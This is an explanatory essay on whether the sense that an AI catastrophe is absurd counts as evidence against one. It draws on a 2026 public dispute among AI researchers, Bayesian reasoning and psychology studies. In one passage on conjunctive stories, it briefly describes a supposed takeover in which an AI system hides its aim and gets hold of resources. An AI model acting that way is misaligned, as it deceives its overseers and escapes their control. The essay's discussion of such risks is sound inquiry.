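# Whether the sense that an AI catastrophe is implausible counts as evidence against it

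## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes the death of a large share of humanity. No such event has happened, and people who know the field well disagree about whether one is likely, remote or not worth discussing. They disagree partly about how fast the technology is improving and whether people can keep control of it, and partly about what counts as a reason to believe or dismiss the risk. Many people find the scenario absurd when they first hear of it and dismiss it for that reason. Those who worry about it reply that a feeling is not an argument. In September 2026 the disagreement spread from specialist forums to television news.

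### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, in a post reproduced in full in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He was worried about future systems, and called the risk from existing models "low", according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill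 All Humans'* (2026).

Some critics rejected the idea of an AI catastrophe itself. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Others objected to the probability given for it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, criticized a "made-up probability", and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air".

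Three questions are tangled together here, and an answer to any one of them leaves the other two open.

The sense of implausibility is the immediate feeling, before a person has weighed any argument, that a scenario is unthinkable or not to be taken seriously. This feeling might be evidence, as an experienced mechanic's unease about an engine is, but it might not be if the scenario is unlike anything the person has experienced.

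People can use the word "absurd" to report a feeling or to sum up an argument, and the strength of their language doesn't reliably show which they are doing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport called the researchers' rhetoric "deranged" and also gave a reason for disbelief. He doubts that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own. Marcus, after using the word "absurd", also disputes the steps by which a superintelligent machine would come to annihilate the species. Someone who has followed an argument and found a faulty step is in a different position from someone who has declined to follow it, even if both call it absurd.

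Gold grants that AI poses serious risks and thinks it reasonable to warn people about them, but he disputes the figure of 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and a well-known sceptic, has called any guess a wild one and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison fits a wide range of figures. The claims also cover different periods, since Marcus's title denies extinction by 2030, the date Coxon used, while Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036. A person could accept both Marcus's denial and Hubinger's estimate by placing nearly all of the risk after 2030.

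What to do about the risk is a separate question. A RAND researcher who had studied whether AI could kill everyone wrote in Scientific American that the claim is "not absurd", but argued in the same piece against shutting AI development down as a precaution. Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written a month after his first article, that the probabilities were irrelevant and that the real counter-argument lay in how the industry had framed the debate. So a person can think the scenario is possible and oppose drastic measures, or think the probability estimates are worthless and still want the companies reined in.

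### Credence, prior and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for their credence that AI will cause disaster. The Spectator (2025) explained that a p(doom) of 0.1 means the speaker thinks disaster is 10 per cent likely, and called the practice pseudo-scientific.

A credence, or degree of belief, differs from a frequency such as an airline's accident rate, which comes from counting flights and crashes. Nobody can count AI extinctions, so Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, described p(doom) as a hunch with a percent sign. Some people who worry about AI agree with that description. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are giving their "gut feeling".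 The open question is whether some hunches are better than others, and it applies to very low credences as well as high ones, because "it won't happen" is also a credence, close to 0.

A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The terms are relative to the evidence in question: this morning's posterior is this afternoon's prior. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

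posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule follows in two lines from the definition of conditional probability. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence and P(C | E) for the probability of C given E. Then:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(not C | E) = P(E | not C) × P(not C) / P(E)

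Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. The right side is then the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

A smoke alarm is an everyday example. Suppose the chance of a fire in a certain flat on a given evening is 1 in 10,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that the alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and 1% of evenings without one, mostly because of burnt toast. If the alarm sounds, the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95, and the posterior odds are 95 to 9,999, about 1 to 105. The credence in a fire should then be just under 1%.

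The alarm was strong evidence of a fire, since it multiplied the odds by 95, but a fire is still very unlikely because it was so improbable to begin with. Having good evidence for a claim is different from the claim being probably true, and people who argue about AI mistake each for the other. A low credence also doesn't settle what to do. Almost everyone in that flat would get up and look if there were a 1 in 100 chance that the building was on fire.

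### What counts as evidence

Under this rule, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. A ratio below 1 makes it evidence against the claim, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes it irrelevant, however vivid it is. If an observation would count in favour of a claim, its absence counts against the claim, though often much more weakly or strongly. In the flat, the alarm has a 5% chance of staying silent if there is a fire and a 99% chance if there isn't. That is a ratio of about 1 to 20, so silence should cut the odds of a fire to about a twentieth of what they were.

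This definition is wider than the everyday meaning of the word. When Gold writes that Hubinger's number has no evidence behind it, he means that it does not come from data, a model or observations of past cases, and he is right about that. But testimony, analogies, the behaviour of present systems and even a feeling can be evidence in the wider sense, provided they turn up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. They may be weak evidence, but under this definition we can't dismiss them just because they are not measurements.

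Anthropic's own researchers say they are afraid, and this is evidence of danger if they would be more likely to say so when the danger is real than when it is not. Axios reported critics who hold that the companies hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. If that fully explains the warnings, researchers would give them whether or not the danger was real, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) relates that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and so no longer gained from talking up its value. If so, a false alarm for money becomes a less likely explanation, and the ratio rises.

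It doesn't answer a different doubt, though. Marcus and Ball both accept that people like Coxon mean what they say, but doubt that skill in building AI makes anyone a good judge of human extinction. A sincere person with poor judgement about extinction would warn of catastrophe even if none were coming. People can disagree about what the ratio is then, but it seems unlikely to be exactly 1, because researchers who work with unreleased models would presumably be somewhat less inclined to talk this way if they saw nothing troubling in them. Nothing in the September exchange seems to make the ratio very large either. By the same test, the sense that an AI catastrophe is implausible is evidence against one if, and only if, false scenarios provoke that sense more often than true ones do.

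### Catastrophe, extinction and tail risk

A credence must be in a definite claim, but "doom" can mean several things. Axios noted that some people use it for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The September statements varied in the same way. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano treated mass death as something that could follow from losing control, so the two have separate probabilities.

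Forecasting studies usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. AI extinction is the stricter case in which AI ends humanity. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament that counted a surviving population below 5,000 as extinction, so forecasters didn't have to decide whether a few people might survive. Since an event that ends humanity also kills more than 10% of it, nobody can consistently think extinction more probable than catastrophe over the same period. But a person can find a disaster that kills a billion people quite credible and one that kills everybody nearly impossible, so calling the extinction claim absurd doesn't imply that they think catastrophe is absurd too.

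A tail risk is an outcome that people judge unlikely and that would be very bad. The name refers to the thin ends, or tails, of a probability graph, which represent rare, extreme results. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe deny that it is a tail risk, though writers often use the term as if it were neutral. A one-in-ten chance of a crash would not be called a tail risk of boarding a plane, and several well-known estimates for AI are at least that high. Hubinger's is above 10%. Hinton's is 10% to 20%, and he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's was "not unreasonable". Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's outcome is vaguer than extinction, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Shendruk's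 list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, above 95%.

At the other end, some sceptics put the chance below one in a million, so even "tail risk" may overstate the danger as they see it. We can measure the gap between these views with the odds form of Bayes' rule. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and one in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999, so the first is about 111,000 times the second. To move from the sceptic's position to Hubinger's, a person would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of that size. That is roughly seventeen independent observations, each twice as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it is not. Moving the other way would take equally strong evidence against the danger.

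## When a sense of implausibility is evidence

How strongly the sense of absurdity counts against an AI catastrophe depends on how much more often false scenarios provoke it than true ones do. People who argue about the feeling rarely consider both frequencies. Sceptics observe that most absurd-sounding predictions turn out false, but that would hold even if the feeling were worthless as evidence, because most dramatic predictions turn out false whether or not they sound absurd. The usual reply, that many true things once sounded absurd, leaves out how often false things do.

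How far a sense of absurdity should lower credence in a scenario depends on how often true scenarios also feel absurd. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 scenarios are true, so that the prior for each is 5%, and that 90% of the 1,900 false ones, or 1,710, feel absurd. If 70% of the true ones also feel absurd, then 70 of the 1,780 scenarios that feel absurd are true, and the credence for each of these falls from 5% to about 3.9%. If only 5% of the true ones feel absurd, then 5 of 1,715 are true, and the credence falls to about 0.3%.

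| True scenarios that feel absurd | False scenarios that feel absurd | Likelihood ratio of the feeling | Credence if the scenario feels absurd | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.056 | 0.3% | 33.3% |

The feeling is the same in both rows, so a person can't tell from it which row applies. In the first row, nearly everything feels absurd, so a person learns little from one more scenario that feels absurd and more from the occasional one that doesn't.

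Nobody has measured these percentages for scenarios like AI catastrophe. But psychologists have studied what leads people to call an event impossible, and their results give some idea of whether a true scenario of this kind would seem implausible.

### What makes true things feel absurd

Young children deny that many unusual things can happen. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked 159 children aged four to seven about ordinary, improbable and immoral events. Some children were asked whether each event could happen in real life, and others whether it ever had. Both groups mostly said no to improbable events, such as owning a pet peacock or eating pickle-flavoured ice cream, so they apparently mean it when they say such things can't happen.

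One explanation is that children try to imagine how the event could happen, or to remember something like it, and take failure as a sign that it is impossible. Earlier experiments that Pabla and colleagues review fit this account. Children are more willing to accept that an improbable event is possible after hearing about a similar one or, in some circumstances, about how it could happen. What feels impossible to them depends on what they happen to have come across. A four-year-old who has never met a peacock owner has little evidence about whether such people exist.

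Adults do much better with everyday objects. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 descriptions of common actions and gave each one a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. In one, a person bakes a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. They then asked 149 American adults to sort the descriptions into the four categories, with the inconceivable ones labeled "nonsense". Participants chose the intended category for 96% of the probable descriptions, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. They called an improbable event impossible only 7% of the time.

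There is little reason to think that 7% carries over to predictions about AI. If it did, the feeling would be strong evidence, because true scenarios would seldom trigger it. But the improbable items were familiar things in slightly odd combinations, such as chilling a drink with snow or washing one's hair with detergent, and a second group of 50 people gave such items an average likelihood of 45.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. An unprecedented event is more like what the peacock was to the children.

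The second group rated the impossible events 5.0 on average and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the first group had little trouble telling the two kinds apart. So people who call something nonsense, and not just impossible, don't seem to be judging it less likely. Someone who finds human extinction "unthinkable" may likewise be reporting trouble forming the thought, and may give extinction no lower a probability than someone who calls it very unlikely. The test was coarse, though, because the slider had no numbers on it and nobody could have used it to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million.

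Hu and colleagues also ran the descriptions through language models, which estimate how likely a word is to follow the words before it. The models gave the inconceivable endings lower probabilities than the impossible ones, so the statistics of wording are enough to tell the two apart. Hu and colleagues think people probably tell them apart in some other way. But if wording plays any part, a sentence feels unthinkable partly because nobody in one's circle talks like that.

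Disapproval can make an event seem impossible too. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested this with 144 events set in short stories. In one story, recounted in Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down on his way to catch a flight. The events that might follow are ordinary (he hails a taxi), improbable (he fixes the car by banging on it), physically impossible (he teleports to the airport), immoral (he sneaks onto public transport) or irrational (he sells the car for a lift). Half the participants had to say within 1.5 seconds whether each event was possible, and the other half had time to think.

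According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), the people with time to think called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those in a hurry called as many as half impossible. Time pressure also made people more likely to call irrational acts impossible, but the effect was smaller. Watkins and Brandt (2019, *The moral landscape of war*) later replicated the finding about immoral acts in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the design before the researchers collect data.

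Some of these answers may be about permission. "You could not do that" can mean that an act is beyond someone's power or that it is not allowed, and Pabla and colleagues suspect that adults sometimes take the question in the second sense. They point to a later experiment in which adults who had been told to deliberate still called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time. Sneaking onto a bus is so obviously possible that people who deny it after deliberating are probably answering a different question. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why people give such answers more often when hurried, unless hurry also makes them more likely to think the question is about permission.

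Phillips thinks the habit is useful because people choosing what to do save time by never considering wicked or stupid options. "Ordinary people want to be practical about the world," Cushman told the Harvard Gazette. But the habit is a bad way to predict what other people will do. Most stories of AI catastrophe require somebody to do something immoral or irrational. In the version that spread in September 2026, companies keep building systems that their own staff think might kill everyone. The thought that nobody would do that may be a sound judgement about people's motives, or it may be the same reflex that makes fare-dodging look impossible for a second and a half. The experiments concerned small acts by individuals, so extending the effect to the conduct of whole industries is a guess.

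AI catastrophe also looks like a film plot. When researchers at Cambridge announced a centre to study threats to human survival in 2012, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, and one headline called it the "Terminator centre". People tend to dismiss a claim that resembles a silly one, whatever its merits. But film-makers choose plots that will hold an audience, which has little to do with whether the events will happen.

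Taking human extinction seriously can also make a person look like a crank. For people who work on AI, it implies that their profession, which may be a large part of how they see themselves, is doing harm. Part of their sense of absurdity may be embarrassment or self-defence. Embarrassment depends mainly on who else holds the view, so it can fade when respectable people start to say the same thing, even without a new argument.

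Unfamiliarity, wickedness, resemblance to fiction and embarrassment all make a scenario of this kind more likely to feel absurd, whether it is true or false. They therefore push the likelihood ratio towards 1, which makes the feeling weaker evidence in either direction. They don't make ridicule a reason to think a scenario is true.

### What makes false things feel likely

The same standard applies to alarm. The dread someone feels after reading a detailed account of an AI takeover is evidence for a takeover only if true scenarios produce such dread more often than false ones do. Several things can produce dread whether or not the scenario is true.

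Detail can make a story seem more plausible, but adding a condition can never make it more probable. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the second number is at most 1. People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group to estimate the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although every flood in the second description also fits the first. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made it easier to picture.

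Accounts of AI catastrophe often describe a sequence of steps: a company builds a certain kind of system, the system acquires a certain aim, it hides the aim, it gets hold of certain resources, and so on. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole story has a probability of about 33%, though a reader who found every step convincing may well feel surer than that. But the same disaster might come about in ways the story doesn't describe, so refuting the story's details falls far short of showing that the catastrophe won't happen.

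*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* summarises research in which people judge a claim more likely to be true when it is easy to perceive, imagine or recall. Sometimes that ease comes from something relevant, such as a coherent argument, but it can equally come from a clearer typeface or from having met the claim before. People are better at noticing the feeling of ease than its source.

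Repetition is the best-studied case. In these experiments, people typically read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that repeats some of them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 of a standard deviation, a small but dependable increase.

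It is less clear whether repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim they find preposterous. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it didn't reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, while *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites others in which it worked even on highly implausible ones. If it does work on such claims, someone whose colleagues often talk about AI extinction will find extinction easier to believe in for that reason alone, and someone whose colleagues keep saying that talk of the danger is marketing will find that easier to believe.

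### The case for trusting the feeling

Some philosophers would say that a person is entitled to begin from the sense that an AI catastrophe is absurd. Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it, in the absence of defeaters (grounds for doubt). He explains the principle in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. "Seems" covers intuition and memory as well as sight. So if someone considers the matter and it seems to them that machines are not going to kill everybody, the principle gives them some justification for thinking so.

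Huemer's best-known argument is that it is self-defeating to deny that appearances can justify beliefs. He argues that every belief that is a candidate for justification rests in the end on how things seem, including the denial itself. If the denial is true, then it is unjustified. Laurence BonJour and other critics answer that perhaps only some appearances justify beliefs. They also demand a reason to think that a given appearance is reliable, which is close to the likelihood-ratio test. Huemer replies that this reason would need a further reason to show that it was reliable, and so on without end.

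Both sides can be right about someone who has no information about how well the feeling tracks the truth. That person may as well start from how things seem. Information can change this, and Huemer allows for it by describing two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight to the hand. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is unreliable in the circumstances, as when somebody learns that a red-looking object is under a red lamp. The psychology of impossibility judgements is an undercutting defeater. It gives a reason to trust the sense of absurdity less but no reason to expect a catastrophe, just as learning about the lamp gives no reason to think the object isn't red.

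Under the principle, the sense that a catastrophe is implausible also provides only "some" justification for believing it won't happen. Lowering its estimated probability from 5% to 3.9% would be consistent with that, and so would lowering it to 0.3%. Someone to whom it seems that AI will kill us all gets some justification for that belief too. Huemer and other defenders accept that odd beliefs can get some support this way, and add that a belief with very serious consequences may need more justification before anyone acts on it. Wishful thinking provides no such support, because wanting something to be true is different from its seeming true, although the two can be hard to tell apart by introspection.

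The case is harder when an unjustified belief produces the appearance. In an example of Susanna Siegel's that Huemer discusses, Jill thinks for no good reason that Jack is angry, so his face looks angry to her. Huemer holds that Jill is justified in trusting what she sees, because she doesn't know that her belief is influencing it. But by the likelihood-ratio test, if Jack's face would have looked angry to her whatever his mood, its looking angry is no evidence that he is. The same goes for a reader who finds a warning about AI implausible because they had already decided that the people giving it were cranks.

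The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, gives a more practical reason for tolerating the feeling. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project to build a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly because it seemed absurd. A reader objected that many people find some of Alexander's own beliefs absurd, including his belief in AI risk. Alexander then considered how he could make a better argument against Neom. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that would assume the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could investigate Saudi building costs, but that would assume they have no secret construction technology. However far he went, he would end up relying on an assumption that he accepted only because the alternative was ridiculous.

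Everyone therefore relies on absurdity judgements, including people who calculate, but people disagree about where it is reasonable to stop. When writing for others, Alexander suggests stopping at the first level where the readers agree. By that rule, he can simply call Neom "absurd" because his readers already thought it hopeless, but he can't do the same for AI catastrophe, since informed people disagree about it. He remembers looking for rebuttals of a book about extrasensory perception when he was young and learning nothing because he found only people who jeered at it.

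Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer for someone thinking alone. The most useful is to make predictions and keep score. If things that a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is too quick to call things absurd. Another is to ask why the idea came up. Nobody needs to consider whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, but when a government commits $500 billion to a project, a critic who calls it absurd should explain why the government is doing it. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is a megalomaniac whom nobody dares to contradict, though he concedes that he dislikes explaining away the other side's motives. A sceptic about AI catastrophe should likewise explain why some researchers say they are afraid, and the usual explanations are hype and groupthink.

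"AI risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" can also be shorthand for several arguments that people don't usually spell out, some of which are reasonable.

The broadest evidence of this kind comes from history. Someone with no initial opinion on whether the distant future contains people might observe that most ways of arranging matter don't include any. But for about 12,000 years, through plagues, famines and wars, human beings have produced and consumed more and more of what they like. A trend this long is evidence that it will continue, and an AI catastrophe would end it. Few people who laugh at doom have this trend in mind, but they do have a sense that civilisation keeps going.

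The trend is weaker support than it looks. One version of the growth curve reaches infinity around 2047, so the model behind the reassurance breaks down in the period that the argument is about. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. To that extent, survivors would see an unbroken record whether such disasters were common or rare. Surviving old dangers is also weak evidence about a new one.

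The next argument is that clever theories fail in ways nobody expected. Someone who has seen many good-looking arguments collapse can reasonably be less than fully convinced by a case for AI catastrophe, even if they can't find a mistake in it. This is a strong reason for doubt, but it also applies to detailed theories of why AI will be safe. It favours the sceptic only if we should expect safety when all the theories fail, and to support that expectation the sceptic needs the historical trend or something like it.

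An idea's appearance in science fiction can be evidence against it, even though many ideas in science fiction have come true. Suppose that ideas reach the public either because they are sound or because they make good stories. Out of 1,000 ideas, let 100 be sound and 100 make good stories, with 10 in both groups. The public hears of 190 ideas, of which 100, or 53%, are sound. Among the 100 that make good stories, only 10 are sound. So learning that an idea the public has heard of makes a good story lowers its chance of being sound from 53% to 10%, because the story is enough to explain why people have heard of it.

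Ten per cent is also the share of sound ideas among the original 1,000, so in this example an idea's resemblance to fiction only cancels the credit it got for being in circulation. A sceptic who never gave AI catastrophe credit for being widely discussed therefore shouldn't mark it down for resembling *The Terminator*.

Finally, people who warn about AI have motives to be persuasive besides the commercial ones that critics attribute to AI companies. Persuading others gets them attention and donations even if the danger isn't real, and improves their chance of survival if it is. Much of the discussion also takes place online, where bad news spreads best. These are reasons to discount how persuasive the warnings sound, but only weak reasons to think the danger isn't real.

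### The case against

The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that what sounds absurd is false. Its best-known critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doesn't deny that the rule usually works. For example, it sounds absurd that an object would fall upwards, and most objects don't. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes three situations in which the rule goes wrong.

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which an impression of absurdity is unreliable. In the first, somebody knows the underlying laws and should trust them over the impression. A person who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should expect it to rise, however odd that looks. His historical example is the radio inventor Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares on the strength of his "absurd" claim that it would soon be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic.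 The second situation extends the first to any abstract information, such as a body of studies, that should override the impression but doesn't. In the third, the surface appearance of things changes over the period in question. Yudkowsky puts the future in this group. He argues that daily life fifty years from now will look absurd by present standards, so people who rule out absurd futures rule out the one that will happen. He adds that the deeper laws do hold, and that no absurd-sounding event of the twentieth century broke the conservation of energy.

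Yudkowsky writes that over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" would have done better to say "I don't know". If so, in terms of the test, the feeling would be useless as evidence about the future, or worse than useless. But his examples don't support so strong a conclusion, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. They are things that sounded absurd and then happened, so they can only show that true scenarios often feel absurd. To find out whether false scenarios feel absurd more often, someone would have to go through all the predictions of, say, 1900, including the many silly ones that came to nothing. The outcomes of such predictions are on record and need to be counted properly.

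The same reader later noted that "absurd" can mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below one in a thousand or so. The reader thought that a lack of surface plausibility was some evidence about the future, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it could never by itself justify assigning such a low probability to a prediction about the distant future.

Sliding from one meaning to the other can make forecasts much worse. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to each of ten things that sound absurd, a second person gives each of them 10%, and exactly one happens. The second person will have assigned about four times as much probability to the overall result, even though the first person's forecasts were closer for nine of the ten.

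Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examine when intuition becomes skilled. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions are excellent. They set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. For this to develop, the surroundings must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, with practice and good feedback.

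Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely about particular cases found that they were responding to real cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

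Judgements about AI catastrophe appear to fail both. No such event has happened, so nobody has learned the signs from past cases. Nobody will get the relevant feedback in time to improve, either. People can see that a prediction of extinction was false once its date passes, but nobody would survive to learn that one was true. Experience with such predictions can therefore show people only that they are false, and it would do so in a dangerous world too, until the catastrophe happened.

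Alarm about AI meets these conditions no better. Researchers who build AI systems get regular feedback about some things, such as which training methods work, and their hunches about those deserve respect. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor who is skilled with accounts receivable, for example, may be poor at spotting fraud. This pattern would support Marcus and Ball's doubt about AI researchers as judges of extinction risk, and it would apply to Yann LeCun's confidence as much as to Evan Hubinger's fear. How sure someone feels doesn't show whether their intuition is reliable, because intuitions that come from skill feel the same as those that come from a crude rule of thumb.

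A sceptic can reasonably reply that most adults have heard hundreds of sensational claims, from miracle cures to investments that can't lose, and have found out how many of them turned out. Such claims follow fairly regular patterns and people get a fair amount of feedback on them, so the sense that "this sounds like one of those" may well be a skill. How much that sense is worth here depends on whether the warning about AI shares the features that made the other claims false or only their tone. Settling that takes some knowledge of the arguments, because consulting the feeling again can't settle it.

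### Counting the feeling once

Anyone who treats the feeling as evidence has to be careful not to count it twice. The 5% prior in the worked example was set independently of the feeling, but real priors seldom are. If a friend's first guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the friend has very likely already allowed for how silly it sounds, so lowering the 5% because the scenario feels absurd would count the same evidence again. In the worked example, counting the feeling twice is a minor mistake with the weak ratio of 0.78, lowering the credence from 3.9% to 3.1%. With the strong ratio of 0.056, it lowers the credence from 0.3% to about 1 in 6,000.

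Spelling out the reasons behind a sense of implausibility can lead people to count the same evidence twice. If someone finds an AI catastrophe absurd because past prophets of doom were wrong and because the scenario resembles a film, they can count those two reasons or the feeling, but not all three as separate evidence. Similarly, if a hundred people laugh at the idea but have all seen the same films, their reactions are not a hundred separate observations. Worried people double-count too. They may treat the fear an argument caused as confirmation of that argument, or feel more confident because friends who read the same essays agree with them.

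One way to avoid counting the sense of implausibility twice is to base the prior on something the feeling can't have influenced, such as how often comparable things have happened, and then adjust for the feeling. Another is to leave the feeling out and accept that the estimate will be a little too high if it was evidence against a catastrophe.

The feeling also becomes weaker evidence as a person learns more. People who haven't looked at the arguments have to rely mostly on surface impressions, because nobody can investigate every alarming claim. After a careful look, the impression counts only for what it adds to what the person now knows. The likelihood ratio becomes the probability of the feeling given the arguments and a real danger, divided by its probability given the same arguments and no danger. If the feeling came entirely from things like the strange wording and the resemblance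 to a film, it would have arisen whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio is 1, and philosophers would say that the arguments "screen off" the feeling.

A sense of implausibility may still be some evidence against an argument. The nurses who sensed that something was wrong with an infant had information they couldn't yet put into words, and an uneasy reader may likewise have noticed a bad step in an argument before being able to identify it. But the nurses had the training that makes such unease reliable. A reader without it can treat the feeling as a reason to go over the argument again, and should expect to find a bad step. If several attempts turn up none, the unease is weaker evidence than it was at the start. To reject an argument outright because its conclusion is harder to believe than its premises is to make a Moorean argument, which needs a separate defence.

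A sense of absurdity that came from unfamiliarity should fade as a person gets used to the idea of an AI catastrophe, so one that lasts may be a response to something else. But if the feeling fades, that doesn't show it was mistaken, because repetition makes false claims feel truer too.

Some people accept the arguments for AI risk but never come to feel that a catastrophe is plausible. One philosopher who works on AI risk laughed on first hearing of it in 2013, then read the case for it and came to accept it, but still expected at gut level that life would go on as normal. For some years the philosopher took this as a possible sign that the case was wrong, since gut feelings can be wiser than explicit reasoning. The philosopher later came to trust the feeling less, partly because AI brought to mind only a vague notion of tiny robots, while nuclear war brought to mind charred cities and an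 engineered plague brought to mind body bags. Gut feelings are also a poor guide to other things that are certain but remote. Hardly anyone feels the reality of their own death until a doctor shows them a scan, and nobody takes the lack of feeling as evidence that they will live for ever.

The philosopher had also felt surprised by things that they had expected on reflection. In 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. A year earlier, the philosopher would have called something like this very likely, but still felt a jolt on reading about it, as if it had become more probable that we live in a simulation. Someone who already expects an event should barely change their mind when it happens, so a jolt suggests that their gut feeling did not reflect information they already had.

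This had affected a published estimate. The philosopher had written a report that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. The philosopher then imagined standing in front of machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, asked whether 92% confidence in a good outcome would feel right, and decided that 5% had been too low. Probability theory limits how much people can expect their own credence to rise, so someone who expects to be much more frightened later has a reason to be somewhat more frightened now.

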